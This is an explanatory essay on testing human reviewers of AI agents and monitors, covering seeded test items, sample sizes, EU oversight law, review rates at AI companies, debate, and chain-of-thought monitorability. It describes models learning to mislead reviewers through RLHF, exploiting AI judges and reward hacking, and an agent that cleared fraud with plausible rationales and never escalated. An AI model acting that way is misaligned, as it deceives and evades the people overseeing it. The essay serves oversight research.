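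Most of the time saved by the score came from fewer escalations, which fell from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent of purchases. At ten minutes per escalation, this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase. A team that timed only its front-line reviewers would miss most of this saving.

The sham explanations only partly address whether people accept more answers simply because an explanation is present, because a middling risk score gives analysts no clear answer to accept. The analysts noticed that something was wrong with the sham explanations. They said they were less confident and had worse information than with the genuine ones, but their overall accuracy was about the same. The genuine explanations raised analysts' confidence without improving their decisions. Analysts said they were sure of 27 to 36 per cent of their decisions with these explanations, compared with 24 per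 cent with the score alone.

Both experiments used only three analysts, so the results may not apply to others, although these three were the partner organisation's whole staff of fraud specialists. The experiments also introduced the score and explanations in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the results. By the time the analysts saw the sham explanations, they may have learned to ignore explanations.

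In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data. Such explanations resemble the evidence pointers that worked best in fact-checking. One analyst also wanted all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling.

### Good reasons for a worse verdict

A team should first test the system that writes the explanations, a step that takes none of the reviewers' time. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) ran such a test on an agent built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The agent investigated 60 simulated mobile payments, half of them fraudulent, that had been hard for a simpler classifier to judge. It could look up the payment, the classifier's score and SHAP values, other transfers involving the same accounts, and similar past cases. It then gave a verdict and a written rationale.

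The agent was right about 39 of the 60 payments. Treating any classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud gave 43 correct answers. The agent disagreed with this rule on eight payments, clearing all of them when the rule marked them as fraud. Two were legitimate and six were fraudulent. At the retailer's costs, and assuming payments of equal value, missing the six frauds would cost about 11 times as much as clearing the two legitimate payments would save.

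The rationales for the wrong changes were coherent. In one case, the classifier gave a fraudulent payment a 68 per cent chance of being fraud. The agent called the score the strongest evidence and noted that nine different accounts had sent money to the recipient. It then cleared the payment because the most similar past case was legitimate. The agent could have escalated any case to a person but never did.

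A split of six to two could easily arise by chance, so these results don't show that such agents are generally worse than classifiers. Sharma also did not test whether human analysts would have believed the rationales. But the results show that a well-argued rationale is poor evidence of a good decision. If a monitor's written verdicts are no better than its score, a team has little reason to show them to reviewers.

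### Three screens and known errors

If the rationales pass that check, the team can test them on its reviewers. For the deletion flags, it needs at least three versions of the screen:

| Version | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Source only | The command, the lines around it and a link to the folder listing |
| Source and score | The same, with the monitor's estimate of the chance of harm |
| Source, score and explanation | The same, with the monitor's rationale |

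Comparing the version that shows the score alone with the version that adds the rationale shows what the rationale contributes. Without the score-only version, the team might credit the rationale with an effect of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues find this flaw in an experiment on predicting low blood oxygen during surgery. Five anaesthetists worked either without the model or with both its predictions and explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations helped.

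Each reviewer should use all three versions, in short blocks and in varying order, so that practice and tiredness affect each version equally. The software should assign flags to versions at random. Reviewers should have the same number of flags and the same total time with each version, but no countdown on individual flags.

Most real flags make poor test items because nobody knows the right answer yet. The team therefore needs seeded items, which are cases with known answers placed among the real ones. It can take them from resolved incidents or have an agent do something harmful in a safe copy of the system. Anthropic's staff similarly slipped transcripts from an attack exercise into a day's traffic, though they were testing the automated stages of review.

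The seeds should include errors by both the agent and the monitor. For an agent error, a harmful deletion could come with the agent's false statement that the folders contain only test data. Some of these seeds should have a low monitor score, to test whether reviewers ever overrule the monitor. For a monitor error, a harmless clean-up could come with a convincing reason for blocking it. Harmless seeds are needed because a reviewer could otherwise judge every seed correctly by blocking everything.

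Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeds but not which items they are, and their decisions on seeds shouldn't affect live systems. If reviewers compare notes, the seeds should appear at different points in each person's queue. In the meals experiment, everyone saw the AI's first error at the fourth question.

The team should record three results for each version:

- the correction rate
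- the share of harmless outputs that reviewers wrongly block
- the average minutes per item, including the time of anyone who handles it after an escalation

Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that senior analysts always decided escalated cases correctly. A team that uses seeded items can instead follow each escalated case to its final decision.

### How many items are enough

The test needs enough harmful items to detect a change in the correction rate. Let *p*₁ be the rate with one version and *p*₂ the rate with another. If every judgement is independent, the number of harmful items needed for each version is approximately

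*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. In the safety experiment by Shi and colleagues, the correction rate was about 37 per cent without help and 21 per cent with candidate answers. For a fall of that size,

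*n* = 7.84 × (0.233 + 0.166) / 0.16² ≈ 122.

Each version therefore needs about 120 items on which the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong on a tenth of the items, that means about 1,200 items per version and 3,600 for all three. At 3 minutes each, reviewing them would take 180 hours.

Most of those hours can be ordinary work, because most of the items can be real flags. The team needs known answers for about 360 harmful items and perhaps as many harmless ones, and these seeded items add 36 hours. If a tenth of the real flags are also harmful, the seeded items would raise the harmful share of the 3,600 items from 10 to 18 per cent. Reviewers might notice and become more suspicious than usual. Spreading the same seeded items over 12,000 items, or 20 days of the earlier queue of 600 flags a day, would keep the share at about 12 per cent.

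Detecting a smaller fall, from 37 to 29 per cent, takes about 540 harmful items per version, more than four times as many. Adding a rationale to a score could easily have an effect that small, because the rates from Shi and colleagues reflect the answers and rationales together.

The formula also assumes that one person's judgements are as informative as judgements from many people. In practice, some reviewers catch more errors than others. If each version had its own group of reviewers, the required number would grow by a factor of

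1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of harmful items per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's to 1 for identical. Suppose ρ is 0.05. With 20 reviewers per version, the test needs about 170 harmful items per version, or 1,700 items in total. With 10 reviewers, it needs about 300 harmful items, or 3,000 in total. With six, no number of items is enough, because extra judgements from the same six people reveal too little about how other reviewers would do.

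Having every reviewer use all three versions avoids much of this problem, because each person's general ability then affects every version equally. The explanation may still help some people and harm others, so a small team can't assume its results apply elsewhere, though it may only need to know what works for its current reviewers.

Before starting, the team should decide how large a fall in the correction rate it would tolerate. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, and the results are consistent with anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 4. The test hasn't shown that the explanation is safe, even though the difference isn't statistically significant. The team could extend the test or leave the explanation off the screen until it knows more.

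### What the EU's AI Act asks of reviewers

Some teams will also have legal duties, because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these are in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of recent changes by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A system that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but a coding agent that repairs data-analysis software probably isn't.

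The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the oversight rules. The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the law calls automation bias
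- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

As of December 2026, these rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

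A test with seeded items would give useful evidence about some of these duties. If reviewers regularly stop harmful outputs and let harmless ones through, they can probably interpret the system and override it when necessary. If they approve most of the seeded errors, the company will struggle to argue that they oversee the system effectively. But Article 14 sets no minimum correction rate, so no score proves compliance. A high score also isn't evidence that the stop button works.

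The test is weaker evidence about awareness of automation bias, because someone can know about the bias and still follow bad advice, and someone who has never heard of it might catch most errors. The radiologists, for example, rated wrong advice poorly but often followed it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses how difficult the awareness requirement would be to enforce. A company could ask reviewers about the bias or keep training records, but it would still need the seeded items to find out whether awareness changes their decisions.

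Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for focusing on providers, because overreliance depends partly on the circumstances in which people use a system. A provider might test its screen on experienced reviewers who have ten minutes per case, then sell the system to an employer whose staff have two. The provider's results would be weak evidence of how that employer's reviewers would perform, so the employer would need to repeat the test with its own staff, queue and time limit.

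## Reviewing models that are more capable than the reviewer

A team can seed its queue with harmful deletions because it knows which folders are in use. Seeding gets harder when agents do research or write software that nobody on the team could have produced. AI companies face this problem first, because they use their newest models internally and their staff review very little of what those agents do.

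In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) gathered AI companies' figures on agent use and human review for Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the monitors that watch them. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. On the company's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50. OpenAI's reporting from March 2026 implies that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding trajectories (step-by-step records of agents' work) reach a human reviewer.

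### Fifty transcripts a week

The two companies describe their reviews differently. The table sets out what Pistillo and colleagues could establish from their public documents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches a person | About 50 transcripts a week, after automated filtering and AI summarising | Activity that a monitor finds concerning after reading the whole conversation |
| How fast | Almost always within a week, and within a few days early in a model's deployment | Monitor reads within about 30 minutes of the end; the reviewer then has 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the agent |
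| Tests of the human reviewers | Nothing extensive | Listed as future work |

Anthropic also has a self-assessment that attaches a priority score and a one-sentence explanation to a conversation. Such a score can help determine whether anyone opens the conversation. The explanation, like any rationale, is useful only if the reviewer can check it.

Reviewing each flagged transcript for five minutes would take about 8,300 hours a week, or about 210 people working full time, which is expensive but possible for a large company. Reviewing all transcripts for that long, not just the flagged ones, would take more than 100,000 people.

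The small share that people read doesn't prove that harm gets through. If the automated stages reliably picked out the 50 worst transcripts, 50 might be enough. What matters is how many harmful outputs survive every stage. Let *m* be the share of harmful outputs that the monitor flags, *f* the share of those flags that later stages pass to a person, and q0 the reviewer's correction rate. The share of harmful outputs that review stops is then

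*m* × *f* × q0.

In Anthropic's attack exercise, the second stage forwarded four of five planted transcripts, so I use 0.8 for *f*. With invented values of 0.9 for *m* and 0.7 for q0, review stops about 50 per cent of harmful outputs. A better explanation that raises q0 to 0.85 increases this to 61 per cent. But if the filters forward only 30 per cent of the harmful flags, the same explanation raises the total from 19 to 23 per cent, and the team would do better to work on the filters.

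Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies test monitors and human reviewers together by planting deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all agent activity and reporting the share that neither monitors nor people catch. Other fields already run similar tests. US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose known results are hidden from staff. These tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

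Outsiders have already tested some of the automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. One difficulty is that reviewers can read only so many transcripts. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, detecting a large change in the correction rate requires about 120 harmful items per version of the screen. People at Anthropic read 50 transcripts a week in total, so 120 items would take up all of their reading for more than two weeks.

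The other measure is the time from an agent's action to the repair. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run wasn't stopped for another two and a half hours. A quicker explanation would have helped only if the reviewer spent those hours working out what was going on.

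A surge of flags would make these times much longer. At 50 transcripts a week, the 5,000 flags from a large incident would take almost two years to review, though a company would presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

### When the reviewer could not have done the work

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of overreliance, people can choose to do the task without the AI. A reviewer who is less capable than the model doesn't have that option. They can still pass the item to someone else, but if nobody else could do the task either, the review depends on finding a check that is easier than the task itself.

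Such a check sometimes exists even for extremely difficult work. In 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens of text, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person at least 3,500 years to read. But a computer program can check every step of the finished proof, so people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. That takes expertise, but far less time than reading everything the agents wrote.

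Most agent work has no proof checker, but it may still allow easy checks for particular kinds of harm. A reviewer who couldn't have repaired the stock-options software can still see that a delete command points to the live folder. Judging whether the repair is good is much harder, and a persuasive explanation from the agent can do the most damage there.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed how a model can learn to mislead reviewers without anyone intending it. The researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards outputs people are likely to approve. People had three to ten minutes to judge either the model's answers to questions about long passages or programs it had written. After the training, they approved more of the model's work, but it was no more accurate. The share of wrong outputs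 they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for answers about the passages and 18 for the programs.

The same could happen to the explanations on a reviewer's screen. If a company trains a monitor on whether reviewers uphold its flags, it rewards rationales that reviewers accept. Some of these rationales will be easier to check, but others will only be harder to find fault with in the time available.

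In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a strong model to produce work that is easier to check. The model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model learned to predict which solutions were correct. In one role, the strong model earned a reward for correct solutions that the small model accepted. In the other, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that fooled the small model, and the small model then trained on those solutions.

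As training went on, people with little time became better at judging solutions written in the honest role and worse at judging those written in the deceptive role. The method therefore makes honest solutions easier to check, but it can also produce errors that people don't see. Training only for correct answers gave higher scores but made solutions harder for people to assess, so a company that wanted clearer solutions would give up some performance.

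Later studies that used related methods on newer models also had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, mention two from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the models also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, training through debate reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure). Because the judge in the first study was a language model, the result can't show how often the same tricks would have fooled a human reviewer.

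### Relying on the model when unsure

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who had to decide whether to believe answers they couldn't check. They recruited 192 people online and gave them questions that were hard to answer without specialised knowledge. GPT-4 answered about 75 per cent of these correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Participants estimated the probability of each possible answer, talked to the model freely, and then estimated the probabilities again.

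Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did improve accuracy when the model was wrong. Si and colleagues found much the same with arguments for and against factual claims. A good monitor concentrates errors in the queue of flagged outputs, so showing arguments for both answers may help reviewers there more than the overall result suggests. This would still need to be tested with the share of errors that reviewers see in practice.

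In a second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could look things up online. One group also got the model's guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance did not help overall, and after their research both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People may look for material that supports the answer they have read, or find pages that agree with it on minor points. A record of a reviewer opening several sources is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer would have caught an error.

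Recchia and colleagues also went back to a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model outscored both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to be right, although Bowman and colleagues thought that careful cross-examination had helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from a much simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

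A calculation shows how well that can work. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and accepts the model's answer to all the others. If the model is right on a share *a*, whether or not the person knows the answer, their joint accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*) × *a*.

With *k* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.75, the person reaches 82.5 per cent accuracy without evaluating any arguments, which is better than either the person or the model alone. They also correct 30 per cent of the model's errors, because they already know those answers. If a later model correctly answers every question the person knows, the same strategy only matches the model's accuracy and corrects none of its errors.

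A team that tests its reviewers on easy seeded items could measure what the reviewers already know and mistake that for skill at checking. To find out whether reviewers can oversee a more capable model, the team needs seeded items with answers that the reviewers don't know but that specialists or later outcomes have settled.

People also miss errors in an agent's work for reasons other than its greater capability. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it passed all the checks but contained a defect. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

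Some participants ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread what it meant. In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular users of AI had described something similar. Several had not realised that they were no longer evaluating an AI's work until something went visibly wrong, such as a citation to an article that didn't exist.

Showing reviewers of flagged outputs the message "all tests passed" may therefore be worse than showing no message, unless the screen also shows what the risky behaviour is and whether any test covered it.

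### Debates and critics

One proposal for people who can't judge an argument alone is to have another AI attack it. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

Carro and colleagues ran one of the most direct recent tests with people. Across five experiments with 507 participants, non-experts judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read the whole exchange in about two and a half minutes.

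In the basic version, judges chose the correct claim 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. With a single adviser who argued for one of the two answers, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

Debate seems to have helped, but the result isn't as good as the 16-point gain suggests. There were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, and the group's accuracy began below 50 per cent. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error after the debate of about ten points either way. Debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but their final accuracy may have been not much better than chance.

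The comparison with the single adviser also doesn't apply directly to flag review. The researchers assigned that adviser the correct answer half the time, so always agreeing with it would have given an accuracy of 50 per cent. A monitor is usually right more often than that. The result still shows that people couldn't tell from one side's argument whether that side was right.

Combining the answers of several debate judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. A company could use this method for a few important decisions, but it multiplies the reviewer time for each item. By the earlier queue calculation, a method that takes three reviewers instead of one has to triple the correction rate to be worth using on every flag when time is short.

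AI judges are cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help them. Without any instruction about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A panel of near-identical monitors could therefore drop a correct flag after discussion.

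By contrast, AI judges were more accurate than people in an earlier experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged disputed claims about COVID-19 after a debate. They were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges. But these figures are for final accuracy, whereas Carro and colleagues were mainly interested in how much debate improved on what the judge already believed. A capable AI judge can be more accurate than a person while gaining less from the debate.

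Other experiments suggest why results vary so much. In their survey of earlier work, Carro and colleagues report that debate outperformed a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Debate may therefore help partly because it shows the judge relevant evidence, as the selected quotations did in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues.

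A critic has a narrower task than a debater. It lists possible flaws for the reviewer to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code since 2022, but that critics also invent problems. Larger models are better critics, but their work is also harder to criticise, so a company can't assume that its critics will keep up with its agents just because both improve.

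A critique is easiest to use when each objection comes with a short check. A reviewer can check "Line 212 writes to the live folder" by reading one line, and can quickly dismiss it if the problem is invented. A vague objection such as "The overall design may not handle all cases" gives the reviewer something new to worry about without reducing the work of reviewing.

In a 2025 study, Engels and colleagues found that debate worked best of the oversight methods they tested across four games, but that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

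### What a model's written reasoning still shows

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This has been one of the best sources of evidence for monitors and reviewers, because a model sometimes writes that it is about to do something it shouldn't.

In March 2026, reviewers had good reason to rely on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little ability to control this reasoning when asked to. A model with so little control is less able to keep a plan out of what it writes.

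By the end of the year the outlook was worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They studied how well OpenAI's models reason without writing anything down and how far the models can control what they do write. Better basic training and some design changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over what is written. Pachocki and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

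The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before release, reached a similar conclusion on 2 December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected when it warned of the problem in May.

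Written reasoning can still give a reviewer strong grounds to stop an agent, for example when the agent writes that it will ignore an instruction. But these findings make innocent-looking reasoning less informative.

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent before reading the reasoning. Let *s* be the share of harmful cases in which the reasoning reveals the problem, and assume that harmless cases never look suspicious. After reading a clean transcript, the reviewer should put the chance of harm at

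0.3 × (1 − *s*) / [0.3 × (1 − *s*) + 0.7].

If *s* is 0.9, this is about 4 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent action threshold from the deletion example, so the reviewer can let the agent continue. If *s* is 0.5, it is about 18 per cent, and the same clean transcript no longer justifies lifting the block. With these figures, the decision changes when *s* drops below about 0.77. The reviewer cannot tell what *s* is from the transcript, because it reads the same in both cases.

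A team therefore has to estimate *s* by testing each new model rather than reusing the last model's estimate. It can also rely more on records the agent didn't write, such as the file system's log, which shows which folder a command reached.

### Finding the evidence in a long transcript

Such records help only if someone can find the relevant part. An agent may work for hours and produce thousands of lines of commands and results, so a reviewer with five minutes depends on a tool to choose what to show.

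Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well AI monitors do this for software work. They built three sets of cases:

- Task documents from which they had deleted important requirements. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining document left open.
- Programs in which they had changed five behaviours each, while making sure the existing tests still passed. The monitor had to find the changes.
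- One hundred real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention.

They also built a tool that organises the material before the monitor reads and judges it. The tool splits code or a transcript into small pieces of evidence, each with its original location, and groups pieces that belong to the same activity. For a transcript, it links what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. The tool doesn't use a language model, so it can't add invented claims.

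The tool improved most results across eight monitoring models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for locating evidence of the changed behaviours rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1. The improvement was smaller on the real sessions, where one score for finding the right evidence rose from 0.55 to 0.61, the highest any model reached on that measure.

These scores are for AI monitors. Sun and colleagues describe five research tasks in which the tool helped users verify an agent's work, but they didn't test whether people make better decisions with it. If a monitor points to the wrong place in about four sessions out of ten, a reviewer could open the link, find nothing wrong there, and mistakenly lift the block.

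The real sessions may also overstate how well the monitors perform. Sun and colleagues took their targets from later complaints by users, so the set contains only decisions that a user eventually noticed. When a model is more capable than its overseer, the most important cases are those nobody notices, and researchers can measure how well a monitor finds them only by planting changes.

A reviewer's screen could reduce the danger of a bad pointer by showing what the monitor left out. For the deleted files, it might list every time the agent wrote to or deleted from a folder outside the task, with the monitor's choice at the top. The reviewer could then see the three other deletions, even if the monitor had classified them as harmless.

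### Whether short reviews can stay meaningful

Some researchers think human review of agents is already becoming less meaningful. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who approve an agent's actions all day lose track of what it is doing and gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need for the rare times they have to step in.

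They are also concerned about the next generation of models. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary reads well, and a company treats approvals as a sign of success, training will favour agents that write summaries people approve. Later reviewers would then face more persuasive summaries and have less practice at resisting them. Wen and colleagues produced this problem in the laboratory, but here the approvals would come from ordinary work.

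Pistillo and colleagues add an economic reason. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Each step a company automates makes the remaining human steps more costly by comparison, and competitors face the same temptation to remove them. Pistillo and colleagues also expect review to get harder as agents move from carrying out experiments to choosing them, because a subtly bad research direction is harder to spot than a bad command.

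Others expect people to keep a useful role if companies choose carefully when to involve them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action in a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and that they review actions in batches with help from AI. Companies can relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable.

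The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also favour batch review, required checks before risky actions and better displays. They doubt that tools are enough, because reviewers must be alert and skilled to use them. They also want breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to reveal when a reviewer's judgement is getting worse.

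Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, short studies of people using AI, and users' own accounts of losing concentration. It makes a decline in reviewers' skills plausible, but it doesn't measure how flag reviewers' correction rate changes over months. The experiments that favour good displays have the same gap, since most lasted one or two sessions. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, practice made people better at judging sentences unaided, but they were practising the task itself. A reviewer who mostly reads a monitor's conclusions would not get that practice.

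The practical disagreement is about how to show that an agent is reliable. A company that relaxes its checks because reviewers rarely object can't tell whether the agent is reliable or the reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic's trial with analysts showed that reviewers' agreement is weak evidence of reliability. Accuracy can also stay steady while reviewers miss errors they would otherwise have corrected, as happened in the study by Shi and colleagues.

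A company can settle this for itself by planting flaws in the work its reviewers check. Pistillo and colleagues propose doing so for major decisions as well as individual flags. Staff would sometimes receive a deliberately flawed proposal from an agent, and the company would report how many of these proposals staff overrode. If reviewers keep catching the flaws as the agents improve, the hopeful view is right for that company and those decisions. If they catch a smaller share, fewer objections are a warning rather than a reason to give the agents more freedom.

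The test works only if someone knows that the planted proposal is flawed. Once no person can recognize the flaws, a company has to plant ones that a computer can verify or whose effects show up later, and these may not resemble the errors it most needs to catch.

### What five minutes can settle

So whether a short review is worthwhile depends on the question the reviewer has to answer. The table applies the evidence above to questions that could come up when the agent is more capable than the reviewer.

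| Question | Can five minutes settle it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent act outside the folder, account or budget it had permission to use? | Usually | A log the agent can't edit, next to the permissions |
| Does a source contain what the agent attributes to it? | Usually | A link to the passage |
| Should the agent pause while someone finds out more? | Yes, if a pause is cheap and safe | The chance of harm and the cost of each mistake |
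| Did the proof or the tests pass? | Yes, but not whether they cover the right thing | A result from a separate checker, and someone who knows what it should cover |
| Does a large code change do only what its description claims? | No | Independent tests and a longer reading by a specialist |
| Is a new research result correct? | Rarely | A formal check, or repeating the work |
| Did the agent disregard an instruction or misunderstand it? | No | Engineers who can rerun it under changed conditions |
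| Is the agent reliable enough to need fewer approvals? | No | Results on planted flaws over weeks or months |

The reviewer can settle the first two questions quickly because the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's account and reading it takes no special skill. A reviewer can see that a path leads to the live folder just as easily when the agent is more capable. But a more capable agent may find ways to do harm that these checks don't cover, so people who study new incidents need to add to the list regularly.

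The most useful power for a reviewer who doesn't understand the work is the ability to pause the agent. Suppose the reviewer learns nothing from five minutes of reading. In the earlier queue, one flag in ten was on a harmful output, and a missed harm was ten times as bad as a needless block. The reviewer should then pause the agent, because pausing has an expected loss of 4.5, compared with 5 for letting it run. If only one flag in a hundred is on a harmful output, the reviewer should let the agent run, because the expected loss is 0.5, compared with about 5 for pausing. How accurately the monitor flags outputs can therefore matter more than anything the reviewer sees on the screen.

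Questions that a reviewer can't settle in five minutes belong in the slower queue described earlier. To help reviewers recognise these questions, the screen can list what nobody has checked yet, and the form can offer "I could not check this" as an answer, with no penalty for using it.

In the file-deletion case, a reviewer with five minutes can keep the agent paused, confirm that the files were live and have someone start restoring them. But they shouldn't approve the agent's rebuilt testing environment in that time, even if every test has passed, because the agent may have written those tests too.
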